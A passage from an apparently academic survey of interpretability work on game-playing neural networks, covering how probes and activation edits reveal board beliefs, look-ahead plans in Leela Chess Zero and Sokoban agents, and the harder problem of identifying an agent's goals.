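| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The vector represents the network's estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. It evidently could have played better. Everitt and colleagues' measure compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve. If random play wins almost no games, the network would score at most 16.7/43.2, or about 0.39, for the goal of winning from these positions. The low score would be fair, since training never rewarded the network for winning. An observer who saw only the games would probably attribute the weak play to a lack of ability.

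The win rates don't show whether subtracting the vector makes the network careless or makes it aim to lose. A network that aimed to lose and was good at it should lose faster than one that picked legal moves at random.

### Concepts in AlphaZero-style agents

Unlike these move predictors, AlphaZero trains by playing to win. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent that plays the connection game Hex. They looked for nine patterns that human players recognise. One is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and still connect the pieces.

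Researchers trained a linear probe to detect each pattern in the agent's activations. As a control, they trained another probe on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys the pattern. The probes did better on the original boards, especially for patterns already connected to the board's edges, where completing the pattern wins the game.

The researchers also built boards that the agent could win only by using a particular pattern. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help connect pieces. The full program, with search, passed these tests earlier in training than the policy network alone did.

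The probes therefore concern the agent's beliefs about the board, and the specially built boards test its skill. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show a causal link between the two, such as the agent misplaying a bridge because its network failed to recognise it.

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) applied a probing method from earlier work on AlphaZero's chess network to agents that play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. The agent on the smaller board first learned to represent whether it was ahead in pieces. After about 30 of its 100 rounds of training, it also represented threats to the opponent's queen, and after about 50, available checkmates. Hammersborg and Strümke think piece advantage came first because it is a simple and highly predictive proxy for winning.

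A probe for piece advantage could be equally accurate on an agent that treats extra pieces as a sign that it is winning and on one with a proxy goal of collecting pieces for their own sake. Positions where sacrificing a piece helps the player win could distinguish the two. Even showing that an agent has learned a belief about its chances requires a control, because probes could already detect piece advantage and available checkmates in the 6 × 6 agent's network at the start of training.

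### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy network, without any search, of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built like AlphaZero. Many of the puzzles used in the study involve sacrifices. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could edit those for one square at a time.

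"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela works out the checkmate before choosing the knight move, it might store information about the checkmate in its activations for h4, the square where the third move lands.

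To test this, Jenner and colleagues made one small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which are bound to matter.

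They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other components seem to compute what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking them for the relevant type of piece had an effect of at least that size in 60 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

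The edits show that Leela's plans affect its first move, but not what the plans are for, because the researchers decided in advance that the correct line of play was the winning one. They left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong, since they wouldn't have known which line to look for, and they would have missed a plan aimed at something other than winning. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the evidence to up to seven moves ahead and to more than one line of play, but finds that look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

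### When the network doesn't follow its plan

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They fed the activations of intermediate layers directly into the output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network chose another. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and blocking information from the third move's square still made the right move less likely.

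The right line of play involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the network has learned a general preference for safe play, which makes sense in most positions but overrides the plan in these. An observer might take this preference for a goal of keeping its pieces safe. When Sandmann's team ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average, so the training objective would have favoured that move if these positions had come up.

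Leela's value output also rated the position after the right move higher in 97 per cent of the puzzles. This is weaker evidence about the policy's goal, because an actor and a critic can learn different proxies, as they did in CoinRun.

When the researchers edited a late layer to make Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference for safety therefore has a causal effect, but it could be a competing goal or a flaw in skill. If Leela competently pursued safety, it should choose one of the safest moves available in these puzzles, not just any quiet move. The researchers measured the average effect of each layer's preferred moves on king safety and threats, which doesn't show whether those moves were among the safest available.

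These puzzles complicate efforts to separate an agent's goals from its capabilities. The network may have found the right move even when it plays a wrong one, and the agent may not carry out a plan that researchers find in its activations.

### Plans in Sokoban

The Sokoban agents studied for evidence of planning have no explicit world model and no search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the game in which the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries activations from one step to the next, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

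The study counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. To look for plans, the researchers labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". They could assign these labels only after the episode, by checking what the agent had done. Linear probes given only the 32 activations at a square predicted its label far better than probes given the raw observation.

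Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. To test whether the plan caused the agent's behaviour, the researchers edited the plan and steered the agent onto a different route, as in the experiments described earlier that push the agent towards a longer path.

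Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that a similar network has a plan that causally affects its behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moves in circles, which gives it more time to compute. A method that scores how well a goal explains each move would probably treat these moves as evidence against the goal of solving the puzzle, even though they help the agent solve it.

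*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plans. Some channels each represent a direction. High activation at a square in the "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The weights connecting these channels encode how each push changes a box's position. For example, a push to the right moves a box from column 3 to column 4, so the weights can extend the plan from one column to the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which presumably stop the plan from running through them. The activations therefore hold a plan, and the weights hold part of a transition model, a belief about how the game works.

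### Whether the end of a plan reveals a goal

The end point of a plan does not always show what the agent is pursuing. Some plans end at an intermediate step, such as moving a box out of the way. Even a plan that finishes the level may serve several goals that always went together in training, such as putting boxes on targets and ending the level.

The endpoint of a plan is better evidence of the agent's goal if it stays the same when the route changes. An experimenter could block the planned path and see whether the new plan leads to the same place. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* includes a case in which the agent switched the target it planned to use for a box. "Put this box on that target" was only part of the plan, while "put every box on some target" fits both the original and revised plans. An experimenter who had decoded only the original plan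 might have mistaken a detail of it for the goal.

Sokoban also offers few ways to redirect the agent to a different goal. With four boxes and four targets, there are at most 24 ways to pair them. Editing the plan can change the pairing or the route, but every solution ends with a box on each target. Leaving a box anywhere else never solved a level in training, so the network was not trained to treat other squares as final destinations.

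Because part of the plan grows backwards from the targets, an experimenter could test whether the planning mechanism accepts a new destination by editing the activations so that a path also starts growing backwards from an unmarked square. If the agent then found a workable route and left a box there, the mechanism could accept a new destination. But the edit might only have made the agent falsely believe that the square was a target, as with the channels that track cheese in the maze agent. A better test would use a game with red and blue targets, where training sometimes rewarded one colour and sometimes the other.

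### Choosing between food patches

Foraging agents have more destinations to choose from. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes agents trained with PPO in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid based on Craftax. An agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and sleep. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and the agent sees only its surroundings, so it has to remember where the patches are.

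A decoder reading the network's memory could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers interpret this as implicit planning. They describe no edits to the decoded information, so the evidence is weaker than for Leela or the Sokoban agents. An agent that walked between the same few patches out of habit would also be predictable. Training also included an extra task of tracking the agent's position, which probably makes its current position easy to decode and its position a few steps later easy to guess. A fair baseline would be a decoder that receives only the agent's current position, direction and recently visited places.

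The behavioural results are more useful for studying goals. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict which known patch an agent would return to. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had found more food. In some runs, they also favoured patches where their estimate of their own position was more uncertain. Each choice of one patch over another provides some information about what the agent pursues, but it also reflects the agent's beliefs about where the food is. To separate these, an experimenter could edit the agent's memory of how much food a patch had held. An agent that pursued food should then change its choice, while one that returned out of habit should not.

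### Recovering a world model from a policy

The algorithm in *General agents contain world models*, described earlier, recovers an agent's beliefs about how the environment changes, not about the environment's current state. It relies on a theorem about goal-conditioned agents that can carry out multi-step goals. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, is at most δ. For example, if the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time.

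Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If n is greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, and

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and records which way it tries. For example, an agent might have to bet on how many times a lever will open a chest, then pull the lever 100 times. One bet wins if the chest opens at most k times, and the other wins if it opens more than k times. If the lever works 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent takes the second bet when k is 29 and the first when k is 30. The value of k at which it switches shows that it acts as if the probability were about 0.3.

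With P = 0.3, n = 101 and no failures, the bound on the error is about 0.065. It rises to 0.092 if the agent fails half the time. Relative to the probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error could be 0.0045, more than four times P, so even a very capable agent may model rare events poorly.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Players can't undo most moves in board games and Sokoban, so these games break the reachability condition unless starting a new game counts as part of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that the agent sees only partly. It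 also shows that goals with two subgoals can be enough. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that some part of the network stores the model in a readable form or that the agent uses it to plan.

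The result completes a triangle. If an observer knows any two of the world model, the goal and the policy, they constrain the third.

| Known | Inferred | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World model | The algorithm behind the theorem |

Suppose an agent can either take 3 points or pull a lever that may open a chest, and it takes the 3 points. If the chest is worth 10 points to the agent, it must believe that the lever works at most 30 per cent of the time. If it believes that the lever works half the time, the chest must be worth at most 6 points to it. An observer who knows neither the agent's belief nor the chest's value to it can conclude only that their product is at most 3. Even if the observer knows one of them, a single choice gives only a range for the other.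 These inferences all assume that the agent chooses competently.

Probes could help with the second corner. If observers can read the agent's representation of the coin's location, they don't have to infer it from the agent's movements and can use those movements to study its goal instead.

### Probing for a board and probing for a goal

Probes for board state have worked much better than probes for goals, partly because the experimenter knows the true board state. A program can replay an Othello game and label all 64 squares after every move, which gives 3,840 labels for a 60-move game. A CoinRun agent that always pursues the right-hand end of the level provides only one goal label, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance that it is correct.

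| | Board state | Plan | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the true label comes from | The rules and the moves so far | What the agent later does | No independent source, unless the experimenter supplies the goal |
| How often it changes in training | Every move | Every level, and often within a level | Often never |
| When rival labels differ | In almost every position | When the agent could take different routes | Only when the possible outcomes conflict |
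| What a successful edit should produce | The legal moves on the edited board | The edited route | Competent pursuit of a different outcome |

The known labels also help when a probe fails. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but non-linear probes recovered the information, which encouraged Nanda and colleagues to look for a better description. When a probe for "the coin" fails, the experimenter can't easily tell whether the network has no goal representation or represents a different goal, such as the end wall.

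Edits to goals are also harder to judge. The rules of Othello specify exactly which moves are legal after a disc changes colour, but there is no such rule for what an agent should do after its goal is edited. The experimenter has to work out what competent pursuit of the new goal would look like, given the agent's skills.

Editing these networks' beliefs may still be the best way to study their goals. Li and colleagues changed each square of Othello-GPT's internal board in turn and measured how much this affected the probability of its predicted move. In the network trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could perhaps guess the first network's goal from this pattern.

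An experimenter could do something similar in CoinRun by changing the positions of the coin, the end wall and the enemies in the agent's internal representation, without changing the picture on the screen. Any competent agent should react to a change in an enemy's position, so a reaction alone doesn't show that an object is the agent's goal. The agent would have to head for the object's new position. If it headed for the wall's new position and ignored the coin's, this would be good evidence that it pursued the wall, provided that the same edit to the coin's position redirected an agent trained to fetch coins from anywhere.
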